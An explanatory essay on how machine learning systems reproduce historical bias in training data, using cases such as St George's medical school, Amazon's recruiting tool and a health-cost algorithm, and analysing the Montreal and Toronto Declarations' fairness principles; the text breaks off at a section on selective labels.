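# Historical bias in AI training data: how systems reproduce it and how fairness principles are put into practice

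## How a system learns from past decisions

Machine learning builds a program by fitting it to examples, whereas in older methods a programmer wrote out the rules. The examples are often records of how people treated other people, such as whom a firm hired, whom a bank lent to, or whom the police arrested. A program fitted to these records reproduces the patterns in them, including the unfair ones. The problem predates current technology, and one of the best documented cases comes from a London medical school in the 1980s.

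In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to do the first screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors rejected three-quarters of applicants on the basis of their forms alone, and about 70 per cent of those who reached an interview got an offer. Franglen wanted to save time and hoped a program would be more consistent than a panel. He studied how he and his colleagues graded the forms, wrote rules to match, and kept adjusting them. *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), reported that by 1979 the program's gradings had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the panel's. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

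The program's rules took account of sex and race. The national application form had no question about race, so the program sorted applicants into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian" by surname and place of birth. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered the effect by chance in November 1986, when he passed an office where an administrator was entering forms. Collier recalls in *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (2020) that he asked the administrator to set a half-entered application to male and Caucasian. Lower scores were better, and the application scored 19, which meant an interview. The same application scored 37, which meant rejection, when set to female and non-Caucasian. The 18-point gap is consistent with the penalties that IEEE Spectrum gives from the later inquiry: 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 for being a woman, though the magazine describes these points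 as subtracted rather than added.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke complained to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's law against race discrimination. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted the allegations as proven, according to a minister's answer in Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988). Lowry and Macpherson estimated that up to 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin, though IEEE Spectrum puts the number of applicants at 2,500. Sixty is 3 per cent of 2,000, and all those affected were women or ethnic minority applicants.

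The administrator whom Collier met had warned about the program in 1984, but his manager told him to keep it confidential. When an internal review questioned the use of names and birthplaces, Franglen answered that the rules came from data on previous admissions and would make only a marginal difference. The rules did come from that data, so they reproduced the bias in earlier admissions decisions.

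### From application form to decision

Franglen's program was a scoring rule he fitted by hand, not machine learning in the modern sense, and anyone who opened the program could read the penalties. In a modern system, an automatic procedure does the fitting, sometimes adjusting billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. The parts are otherwise much the same, and Baumann (2025) describes their usual form in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*.

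The *features*, written *X*, are the facts about a person used in the calculation. At St George's these were details from the application form, plus a racial category guessed from name and birthplace. The *label*, *Y*, is the recorded answer that the system has to predict, which at St George's was the panel's grading. *Training* means adjusting a function *f* until its output for past cases, *f*(*X*), is as close as possible to the labels. For a new applicant, who has no label yet, the function produces a *score*. A *threshold* turns the score into a decision. In the simplest arrangement, everyone above a fixed number gets a yes and everyone else gets a no. At St George's, low scores got a yes instead, and the cut-off was somewhere between 19 and 37.

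The label deserves the most suspicion of these parts. Baumann's examples of labels include loan repayment and job performance, which happen after the decision and can show whether it was a good one. The St George's label recorded the panel's own decisions and held no information about who became a good doctor, so a program that predicted it perfectly would only have reproduced the panel's choices. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, made the same point to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They argued that if an employer has consistently turned down graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a system trained on those hiring decisions can learn the same preference, because it has nothing to compare the decisions with.

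Ordinary testing does not detect unfair labels. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes how a team building a loan system might divide 1,000 past records, using 600 for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model, and 300 for a final test. The final test shows whether the model works on people it was not fitted to. But the test records come from the same source as the other 700, so if the labels are unfair in those, they are unfair in the test records too. The school's own trial in 1979 had this defect. The program was modelled on the assessors' decisions, and the trial tested it by comparing its grades with theirs for the same applicants.

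### Four outcomes and two rates

A yes/no prediction can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. In an invented example, a school has 100 applicants, of whom 40 would pass the course if admitted, and the system selects 30.

| | Would pass | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 24 true positives | 6 false positives |
| Rejected | 16 false negatives | 54 true negatives |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 40 per cent. The *selection rate* is the share that the system selects, here 30 per cent. The *true positive rate* is the share of capable applicants whom the system selects (24 of 40, or 60 per cent), and the *false positive rate* is the share of the other applicants whom it selects by mistake (6 of 60, or 10 per cent). A more lenient threshold would select some of the 16 capable applicants who were rejected (the false negatives), but it would also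 produce more false positives. Which error is worse depends on who is asked. In Suresh and Guttag's loan example, applicants worry about false negatives and the lender about false positives. "Positive" only means that the system's output was yes, which is bad news for the person concerned when the system looks for fraud or predicts reoffending.

Comparing groups requires a selection rate for each one, which is the share of its applicants who were admitted. The evidence from St George's was limited. Lowry and Macpherson noted that 12 per cent of the school's students had non-European names, against 5 per cent at the Westminster Medical School, and that the school found guilty of discrimination had a better record than most other London medical schools. But these percentages describe only the students admitted. The application form did not ask about race, so nobody knew how many people from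 each group had applied. The commission recommended adding a question about race to the form.

Using the table also requires knowing who would have passed. At St George's, a capable woman rejected by the program counts as a true negative if the panel would have rejected her too, because the panel's opinion is treated as the truth. Better labels only partly solve this, since institutions rarely find out what the people they rejected would have done. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of a court, which can observe whether a prisoner reoffends only if it releases that person.

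### Two meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is systematic error, meaning that an estimate tends to miss in one direction and the misses do not cancel out as data accumulates. Bathroom scales that read a kilogram heavy for everyone are biased in this sense but are not unfair to anyone. In ordinary speech, and in law and ethics, bias means unfair disadvantage to some people. Suresh and Guttag call the word heavily overloaded but keep it, mainly because it is so widely used.

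Bias in either sense can occur without the other. Franglen's program predicted the panel's decisions well, and largely for that reason it treated applicants unjustly. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that it was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". An earlier version of Suresh and Guttag's paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describes the reverse case. In 2018 women led 5 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, so image results for "CEO" that were 5 per cent women would have been accurate. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women, which is a deliberate statistical error when measured against the actual share. Whether the change was also an improvement is a question about values, which checking the data cannot settle.

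### Where the unfairness enters

*Historical bias* is unfairness in the world that the data records accurately. Suresh and Guttag define it as bias that "arises even if data is perfectly measured and sampled". Their example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program derives from large bodies of text to represent the meanings of words. Although the text is genuine and the program summarises it correctly, the embeddings place "nurse" close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men. Embeddings built from one decade's text reflect that decade's prejudices.

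*Representation bias* occurs when the data holds too few examples from some part of the population for the model to work well there. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, took about 45 per cent of its pictures from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. Models trained on it did markedly worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan. Even a proportional sample can have this fault, because a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population also makes up only 5 per cent of the sample, which gives the model few examples to learn from.

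*Measurement bias* occurs when the recorded quantity is a poor proxy for the one that matters, especially if it is a worse proxy for some groups than for others. Much criminal justice data, for example, records arrests as a proxy for crimes. Where police patrol minority districts more heavily, the same conduct leads to more arrests there. Historical bias differs in that it can remain even when the measurement is perfect. A complete and accurate record of every crime might still show more crime in poorer neighbourhoods because of how those neighbourhoods became poor, and a model trained on that record would reproduce the effects of that history.

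The distinction matters because collecting more data fixes only some of these faults. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues at a hospital. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses too many in women. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The other trains a model on human ratings of job candidates and finds that it rarely recommends women. He also adds more women to the data, but the model does not improve because the new ratings come from the same kind of raters. More records correct a shortage of examples, but they don't change the world the data describe or the way it is recorded.

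Whether St George's is a case of historical bias or measurement bias depends on what the label is taken to mean. The gradings accurately recorded the panel's decisions, so if the label means only that, the bias is purely historical. If the school took them as a measure of fitness for medicine, they were a bad measure, and worse for women and minorities, which makes it measurement bias. Suresh and Guttag allow for such overlap, and they treat the hospital's job ratings as a measurement problem. Anyone examining a dataset of human decisions has to ask what the institution believed it was predicting.

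### Direct and indirect discrimination

Lawyers also distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating people worse because of a protected attribute, one on which the law prohibits discrimination, such as race, sex or religion. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The British Race Relations Act of 1976 already covered both. The discrimination at St George's was direct, because the decision changed from an interview to a rejection when Collier changed only the sex and race on the screen.

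Fitted systems can also discriminate indirectly, with no protected attribute among their features. Barocas and Selbst described Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon leave and found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Because American cities are racially segregated, that distance can act as a proxy, or stand-in, for race, and Evolv dropped it. Removing the protected attribute is therefore a weak safeguard. The application form St George's used did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surnames and birthplaces.

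Human selectors could also discriminate without a program. In *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990, two years after the commission's report. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to get a place, even after the researchers accounted for qualifications and other predictors. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which the researchers took as a sign of direct discrimination.

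### What can happen to the old pattern

Suppose a panel used to interview 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. A program fitted to its decisions may select the same shares, which reproduces the pattern, or it may select 35 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women, which exaggerates it. In either case, the institution may add the program's decisions to its records and train the next version on them, so the pattern feeds into new data. A program can reproduce bias even when its method has no fault. Chouldechova and Roth observe that the techniques are meant to fit the data, and that there is no reason to expect them to remove a bias already in it. The Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI, rules out both reproducing and reinforcing discrimination.

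Lowry and Macpherson treated the St George's program as only reproducing the panel's existing bias. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the program's gradings could correlate highly with the panel's even if the gap between groups was different. IEEE Spectrum interprets the correlation figure as agreement in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. If so, the program and the panel would have differed on 100 to 200 of every 2,000 applicants, well above the 60 whom the commission was concerned about. If most of those differences went against women and minorities, the program was harsher on them than the panel was, despite the high overall agreement. When Collier confronted him, Franglen said "It used to be worse". He may have meant that he had softened the penalties, or that the panel had been even harsher.

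The school stopped using the program before the third possibility could arise. But from 1982 the panel no longer graded applications at the first stage, so anyone refitting the program in 1986 would have had four years of the program's own decisions in place of the panel's grades.

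## What the Montreal Declaration requires

The Montreal Declaration (2018) prohibits AI systems that reproduce discrimination as well as those that create it. It therefore rules out one defence of the St George's program, that it treated applicants no worse than the panel it copied. The declaration consists of ten ethical principles, divided into 62 numbered clauses, and a glossary. The Université de Montréal led the work with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funder. The declaration's 18 credited authors are mostly professors at Quebec universities. They include the two scientific directors, the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac and the design scholar Christophe Abrassart, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Another author, Joëlle Pineau, also ran Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal.

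*Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence* (Dilhac, Abrassart and Voarino, 2018) describes how the public took part. On 3 November 2017, at the close of a two-day forum, the team presented a short preliminary version based on seven values, including justice. Over the following year it held 15 workshops with more than 500 citizens, experts and interested parties. Small groups discussed scenarios set in 2025, naming the ethical problems and then proposing measures. The Montreal Declaration's website gives the example of AlterEgo, an imaginary classroom assistant that detects learning disabilities. The group discussing it asked whether a child would have to live with the resulting profile throughout their schooling, and saw a real risk of discrimination. The university published the final text on 4 December 2018, according to its announcement,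 *Developing AI in a responsible way* (2018).

People can sign the Declaration on its website, either for themselves or for an organisation or company. Signing creates no legal duty, and the text provides for no inspectors, complaints procedure or penalties.

### Create, reinforce, reproduce

Under clause 6.1 of the Montreal Declaration, AI systems "must be designed and trained so as not to create, reinforce, or reproduce discrimination". The clause lists social, sexual, ethnic, cultural and religious differences, but the words "among other things" keep the list open, so it can also cover age and disability.

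Creating, reinforcing and reproducing discrimination are different failures, and finding each one takes different evidence. Suppose a program learns from the panel that interviewed 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. If it reinforces that gap, comparing its selection rates with the panel's will show this. The same comparison would reveal a gap the program had created, if the panel had interviewed men and women at the same rate and the program did not, perhaps because it had too few records of women to judge them well. The comparison does not reveal reproduction, because the rates are 30 and 20 per cent both before and after. To find reproduction, someone has to judge that the panel's own decisions were discriminatory. A developer who promises only that the software is no worse than the people it replaces has therefore not met the clause.

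"Designed and trained" also covers two kinds of work. Design includes deciding what the system is for, which label it predicts and where to set the threshold. Training covers the data and fitting the model to it. A team that corrected every error in the St George's records, but still had the program predict the panel's gradings, would have improved the training and left the fault in the design.

Clause 6.1 does not mention the use of AI, so it would not plainly apply to an employer who bought a carefully built program and set a threshold that excluded most women. The equity principle's opening sentence does cover use, but only in general terms. It requires the development and use of AI to contribute to a just and equitable society.

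The Declaration comes closest to describing historical bias in its glossary entry on "path dependency", which is when old decisions, once thought rational, continue to shape new ones because of habit or the cost of change. The entry's example is a city built for cars that now buys software to optimise traffic instead of reorganising its transport. According to the entry, training data "can sometimes reinforce old organizational paradigms that are now contested". The same mechanism was at work at St George's, although the entry does not discuss discrimination.

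### Neutrality or active correction

Clauses 6.2 and 6.3 go further than 6.1 by requiring AI development to help eliminate domination based on differences of power, wealth or knowledge, and to reduce social inequalities and vulnerabilities. It is debatable how much of this responsibility falls on someone who builds a single system.

Suppose the 10-point gap between men and women has two causes. Four points come from assessors who marked women down, and the other six come from women's lower science grades, which resulted from their schools teaching less science. On a narrow reading of the equity principle, the builder has to remove the four points, which makes the program neutral between equally qualified applicants. On a broad reading, leaving the other six in place continues an inequality, so the builder should also address those, for example by judging grades against what each school offered.

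The wording gives some support to the narrow reading. Clause 6.1 applies to AI systems (AIS), whereas 6.2 and 6.3 apply to "AIS development", which more naturally means the whole field. A hiring tool can do little about inequality in a country, though a government's AI policy can aim to reduce it. The consultation also supports the narrow reading. Dilhac and colleagues report that workshop discussions of justice divided into two issues: avoiding discrimination by finding bias-free mechanisms, and making sure that AI narrows economic and social inequality. The drafters put both under the equity principle but in separate clauses.

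Supporters of the broad reading can appeal to the rules of interpretation at the front of the Montreal Declaration, which do not allow a reader to treat 6.3 as if it required nothing. The principles are not ranked, although circumstances may justify giving one more weight than another. Readers may interpret them differently, but each interpretation must be coherent and take account of the social, cultural, political and legal setting.

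Even the narrow reading requires correction, because a program that fits the recorded decisions faithfully will keep the whole gap. To remove the four points, the builder has to depart from those decisions deliberately. The disagreement is therefore about how much to correct. Under the most defensible reading, the builder is responsible for the four points, and whoever decides what the system is for, such as the public body that commissions it, is responsible for the six.

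The legal scholar Raso (2024), in *Responsible AI*, objects that clause 6.2 mentions only power, wealth and knowledge, so that hierarchies of race, gender or immigration status appear acceptable. This is too strong, since clause 6.1 expressly prohibits discrimination on ethnic and sexual grounds. But the text is unbalanced, because the duty in clause 6.2 to help eliminate domination mentions neither ethnicity nor sex.

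### The clauses that support 6.1

Several other clauses of the Montreal Declaration affect how a developer or user could comply, and St George's would have broken some of them. Clause 7.2 requires developers to consider social and cultural diversity from the moment they conceive an algorithm, and clause 7.3 requires the places where people develop AI to be inclusive and reflect the diversity of society. A more varied group of assessors might have questioned a rule that deducted marks for a foreign surname, although a diverse team does not make the records fairer.

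Clause 8.3 requires systems to be tested before release, and the tests must be open to public authorities and stakeholders. The tests concern reliability, security and integrity, and the clause does not mention discrimination. The 1979 trial at St George's could have met a reliability requirement without showing whether the system was fair.

Once a system is in use, clause 5.2 calls for decisions that its users and the people affected can understand. A justification must disclose the most important factors, in the form people would expect from a human decision-maker. A St George's applicant who was told that her surname had counted against her would have had a strong complaint. Clause 5.3 gives the relevant authorities and stakeholders access to the code, and clause 5.5 opens the code of public authorities' decision-making algorithms to everyone, except where misuse would be seriously dangerous.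 But a modern system's code may consist largely of general instructions for fitting and running a model, while the discrimination lies in the training data and the fitted numbers. Clause 5.3 doesn't expressly cover either, so an authority that relied on its exact words could receive the code and learn very little.

Clause 5.4 requires people to report errors and undesirable effects to the authorities, stakeholders and those affected. It rules out orders like the one telling the St George's administrator to keep his warning confidential.

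Clause 7.4 requires systems to avoid using data to lock people into a profile, especially in education, justice and business. AlterEgo raised this concern because a label given to a child in one year could determine how teachers treat that child for years afterwards. Clause 9.2 requires a person to take the final decision wherever it affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation, if time and circumstances permit. That decision must be free and informed, so a clerk who approves every score does not satisfy the clause. Human control may not correct historical bias, because people made the original biased decisions. Evidence is also needed on whether reviewers catch a system's errors.

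### What the text leaves open

The glossary of the Montreal Declaration defines "filter bubble" and "rebound effect" but has no entry for discrimination, bias, fairness or equity. The text also gives no measure for detecting them. Two auditors could both read clause 6.1 correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the invented admissions program above, with its six remaining points. Anyone who wants to show compliance has to supply a definition, perhaps from local law, and then choose a numerical criterion.

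The Declaration's privacy clauses can make bias harder to measure. Under clause 3.6, people must have extensive control over the collection and use of their personal data, and a service may not require them to give up that control in return for access. But an auditor who does not know applicants' ethnicity cannot calculate selection rates by ethnic group, as happened at St George's. Clause 3.7 leaves people free to donate data to research organisations, which helps an outside study more than a company checking its own system. Under the rules of interpretation, each principle's limits generally depend on the others' fields of application. A sensible compromise would be a voluntary question about ethnicity, with the answers stored separately and available only for testing. The Declaration does not include this compromise, which also has a weakness, since people who decline to answer may differ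 from those who answer.

In autumn 2023, *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* (Bretel, 2023) reported interviews with about ten organisations that had signed the Declaration. One recommended avoiding discrimination by working with data that are not "too" personal or sensitive. This protects privacy, but it leaves in proxies such as postcode or birthplace and removes the information an auditor would need to detect them. Another participant took the more useful view that even when a product's effects are not fully equitable, measuring them can show how much it still needs to improve.

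Clause 9.5 has the most troubling gap. If a system has proved reliable and was used as intended but still causes harm, "it is not reasonable to place blame" on those who developed or used it. The glossary defines a reliable system as one that performs the task it was designed for in the expected way, with a probability of success between 51 and 100 per cent. The St George's program probably meets both conditions, because it was designed to grade applicants as the panel did, its grades closely followed the panel's, and the school used it for that purpose.

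The threshold of 51 per cent is also far too low when one outcome is much more common than the other. The assessors rejected three-quarters of applicants on the basis of their forms, so a program that rejected everyone would have matched their decisions 75 per cent of the time. That program would be reliable by the glossary's definition, even though it treats every applicant the same.

Other clauses ease the problem in some ways and worsen it in others. Under clause 9.4, people are responsible if their negligence allows a system to commit an offence, which could include unlawful discrimination. Clause 9.5 does not say that developers must have complied with 6.1 to be protected, though this condition could be inferred because the principles limit one another. Under clause 9.1, only human beings can be responsible for decisions based on a system's recommendations, so if 9.5 excuses both the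 developers and the users, nobody is responsible when a reliable system discriminates.

### The Toronto Declaration

The human rights organisations Amnesty International and Access Now launched another Canadian declaration in May 2018, while the Montreal workshops were still under way. The Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, is based on existing human rights law and deals almost entirely with discrimination. It therefore defines discrimination, which the Montreal Declaration does not, as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference, on grounds such as race, sex or religion, that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. Because effect alone is enough, a builder cannot answer a complaint by showing that they meant well or left race out of the features.

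The Toronto Declaration also sets more specific duties than the Montreal Declaration. Companies should look for both direct and indirect discrimination and consider whether their datasets reflect "historic or systemic bias". Developers must correct for discrimination in the model's design, its impact and their choice of training data, and must submit systems with a significant risk of human rights abuses to independent audit. If the risk is too high or impossible to reduce, the company should not deploy the system in that context. The Montreal Declaration has no equivalent rule for discrimination. The Toronto Declaration also explicitly requires states to take proactive measures to eliminate discrimination.

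It also approaches responsibility from the victim's side. People whose rights a system has violated must have access to a prompt and effective remedy, and those responsible must answer for the violation. These requirements apply to reliable systems too. Like the Montreal Declaration, it recognises that collecting data can help to reduce discrimination but poses particular difficulties for some groups, who need additional protection. It does not specify what that protection should be or give a numerical test of discrimination.

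The Toronto Declaration is a statement by campaigners and has no more legal force than the Montreal Declaration. Amnesty International's *Human rights for the age of artificial intelligence* describes the Toronto Declaration's ethical framework as legally binding, but that is true only of the treaties behind it, which bind the states that have joined them. The declaration's advantage is that a complainant can trace its definition and many of its duties to existing law, whereas clause 6.1 of the Montreal Declaration depends on voluntary agreement.

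### What principles can do without enforcement

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that AI development is too unlike medicine to rely on principles in the same way, although many AI ethics statements borrow their form from medical ethics. Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a duty to put patients' interests first. They also have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that can punish them. AI developers have little of this. Mittelstadt added that people can agree on a broad word such as "fairness" while disagreeing about what it requires, as the two readings of the equity principle show. Raso makes a similar comparison with engineers and lawyers, whose codes of conduct are just as general but are backed by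 licences and complaints procedures.

The Declaration's official list, *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, has 306 entries, up from 277 in an earlier version. They include the City of Montreal, McGill University, Canada's National Research Council and Quebec's privacy and financial regulators. The count is slightly too high, since the earlier version lists Prologue.AI and Prologue AI separately. CIDOB's *Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, a page from a Barcelona research centre, gives an older figure of more than 2,200 individual signatories.

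The Declaration's influence is easiest to trace in advice and discussion. The website's *Initiatives linked to the Declaration* includes a 2021 report on AI in finance, which Quebec's financial regulator wrote after two years of work with Dilhac's team. It also includes a grid of ethical questions for AI professionals based on the ten principles. Projects to put the text into practice have been modest. One project, on access to AI for people with disabilities, received $13,276, according to the Declaration's news page from December 2023.

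There is less evidence that signing changes what an organisation does. Bretel contacted nearly 150 signatories to get the ten or so interviews, and those who agreed were probably among the more committed. Even so, Bretel concluded that AI organisations were still working out the ethical and legal problems in their own situations. Many signatories had little connection with computing and read the text as a general code of ethics. The study was mainly about responsibility, so it does not test clause 6.1, and it is not fully independent because Dilhac was one of its supervisors.

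The Montreal Declaration anticipates part of Mittelstadt's objection. It describes itself as "an open guidance document", which people should revise as knowledge, techniques and experience of AI develop, and says that its principles remain general and abstract. This is a fair answer to the charge of vagueness, because no single definition or measure would suit hospitals, banks and city governments in several countries. But it depends on someone interpreting the principles and revising the document. The Declaration's website still carries the 2018 wording, including clause 9.5. In 2023, Bretel saw no need to update the concepts, though the accompanying recommendations might have to change.

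The Declaration's openness to revision does not address enforcement, but the drafters were closer to Mittelstadt on that question than their critics might expect. Alongside the principles, they published eight recommendations, including a policy for auditing and certifying AI systems. Members of the public had asked what the text would change and whether it was only a vain university exercise, and Dilhac and colleagues accepted that these questions had merit. They also report that participants at every workshop table, whatever field they were discussing, agreed on three priorities: training for everyone, independent oversight of AI, and legal provisions.

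## Finding past unfairness in the training data

Auditors can look for discrimination in past decisions before anyone trains a model. They first ask who produced the labels and for what purpose, then whether the labels record merit, behaviour or somebody's judgment. Next they look for people whose outcomes nobody recorded, and finally for features that reveal a protected attribute. They start with the labels because almost every later test treats them as correct.

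### An example with two groups

A hypothetical institution has records of 2,000 past applicants, 1,000 each from groups A and B. Half of each group was qualified. The assessors wrongly recorded 40 per cent of the qualified applicants in B as unsuitable and judged everyone else correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, recorded as suitable | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified, recorded as unsuitable | 0 | 200 |
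| Unqualified, recorded as unsuitable | 500 | 500 |

The assessors therefore labelled 50 per cent of applicants in A and 30 per cent in B as suitable. A model that predicts these labels perfectly selects 500 people from A and 300 from B, and rejects the same 200 qualified people as the assessors did. It would score 100 per cent on further records from the same assessors. Judged by people's real qualifications, it classifies 90 per cent of applicants correctly, and all of its mistakes are rejections of qualified people in B.

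The institution cannot see this table. It has only its records, which list 500 people in A and 300 in B as suitable. Faultless assessors would have produced the same records if only 300 people in B had been qualified. A gap in the labels is a reason to investigate, but the institution cannot tell from the labels alone whether assessors misjudged people in B or fewer of them were qualified.

Researchers sometimes create this kind of error deliberately to study it. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) took seven datasets popular in fairness research and changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, in the training and validation data only. The share they changed, which they call the flip factor, is 0.4 in the example above. In other runs they removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group, or varied how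 strongly the remaining features revealed who belonged to it. Removing people did less harm than researchers usually assume, while wrong labels combined with revealing features could do far more. The experiments measure only the effects of the added errors, since the test labels came from the original datasets and may have had faults too. Even so, an inspector with limited time should check the labels before counting how many people from each group are in the data.

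### Who produced the label

Most labels began as records kept for another purpose. Insurers record costs to pay bills, and managers rate their staff to set pay. An inspector needs to find out who filled in the record, what instructions they followed, and what they knew about the people they were judging. At St George's, these questions would have led directly to the panel.

The label is harder to trace in the best-known hiring case, an experimental tool that Amazon began building in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) draws on five people familiar with the project, who spoke anonymously to Reuters. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, which covered ten years and came mostly from men. The tool rated applicants from one to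 five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to ignore those terms, but they could still have discriminated in other ways. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

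The most natural reading is that the models learned from past hiring decisions, though Dastin does not specify the label. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, takes a similar view in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, arguing that favouring résumés like those in the training set is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. If the models did learn from hiring decisions, any preference for men among Amazon's recruiters was built into the labels. But the models may instead have learned what a typical applicant's résumé looked like. Women would then have lost points because few had applied, even if the recruiters had been fair. As at St George's, neither label would show who became good at the job.

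### When cost stands in for need

Labels that record behaviour or events can measure the wrong thing, even though they look safer than labels that record opinions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest evidence. It examines a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These services are expensive, so the health systems wanted to offer them to patients with the greatest needs.

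The program used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict what the patient would cost the following year. It did not use race. Patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the extra care. For patients at or above the 55th percentile, doctors received the score and some background information and considered whether to enrol them.

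Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial system works, but this team had the program's inputs and scores, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' health records. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, all in primary care at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. If the scores measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been equally ill. At the 97th percentile of scores, however, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The severity measurements matter because a count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor.

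Testing the program against its own label, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the program predicted cost about equally well for both. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a program that predicted cost accurately had to underestimate how ill Black patients were. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers pointed to other likely causes of the spending gap, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

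The researchers then trained three new models in the same way and on the same kind of data, changing only the label. They looked at the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black patients in top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
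| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those the model selected. The selected patients accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, which would matter to a health system whose main aim was to save money.

According to the paper's abstract, a remedy would have a larger effect, raising the proportion of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual health in the year the program was meant to predict, which no program could know in advance, so the 26.7 per cent is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

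Doctors' involvement made little difference to the proportion of enrolled patients who were Black. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, against the 18.3 per cent expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent. Requiring a person to take the final decision, as the Montreal Declaration does, may therefore do little to correct a biased score.

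The program's maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They began working together, unpaid, on a version for general use.

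According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the product was Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. On 25 October 2019 New York's financial regulator and its health commissioner told UnitedHealth to show that the program was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but the objection was to using predicted cost to decide who needed care.

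Cost can be the right label for a different purpose. The American government pays private Medicare Advantage insurers according to what their members are likely to cost, and *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* explains that the payment formula is designed to predict spending. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) accepts predicted spending as a basis for setting prices and reserves, but not as the only basis for choosing patients who would benefit from more care. An inspector therefore has to compare the label with the decision it will inform. Checking that the label is accurate is not enough. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable, well-measured quantity.

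### People with no recorded outcome

Using only labels that record outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid, does not fully solve the problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. A lender sees repayment only among the people to whom it lent, just as a court sees reoffending only among the people it releases. Researchers call these *selective labels*.

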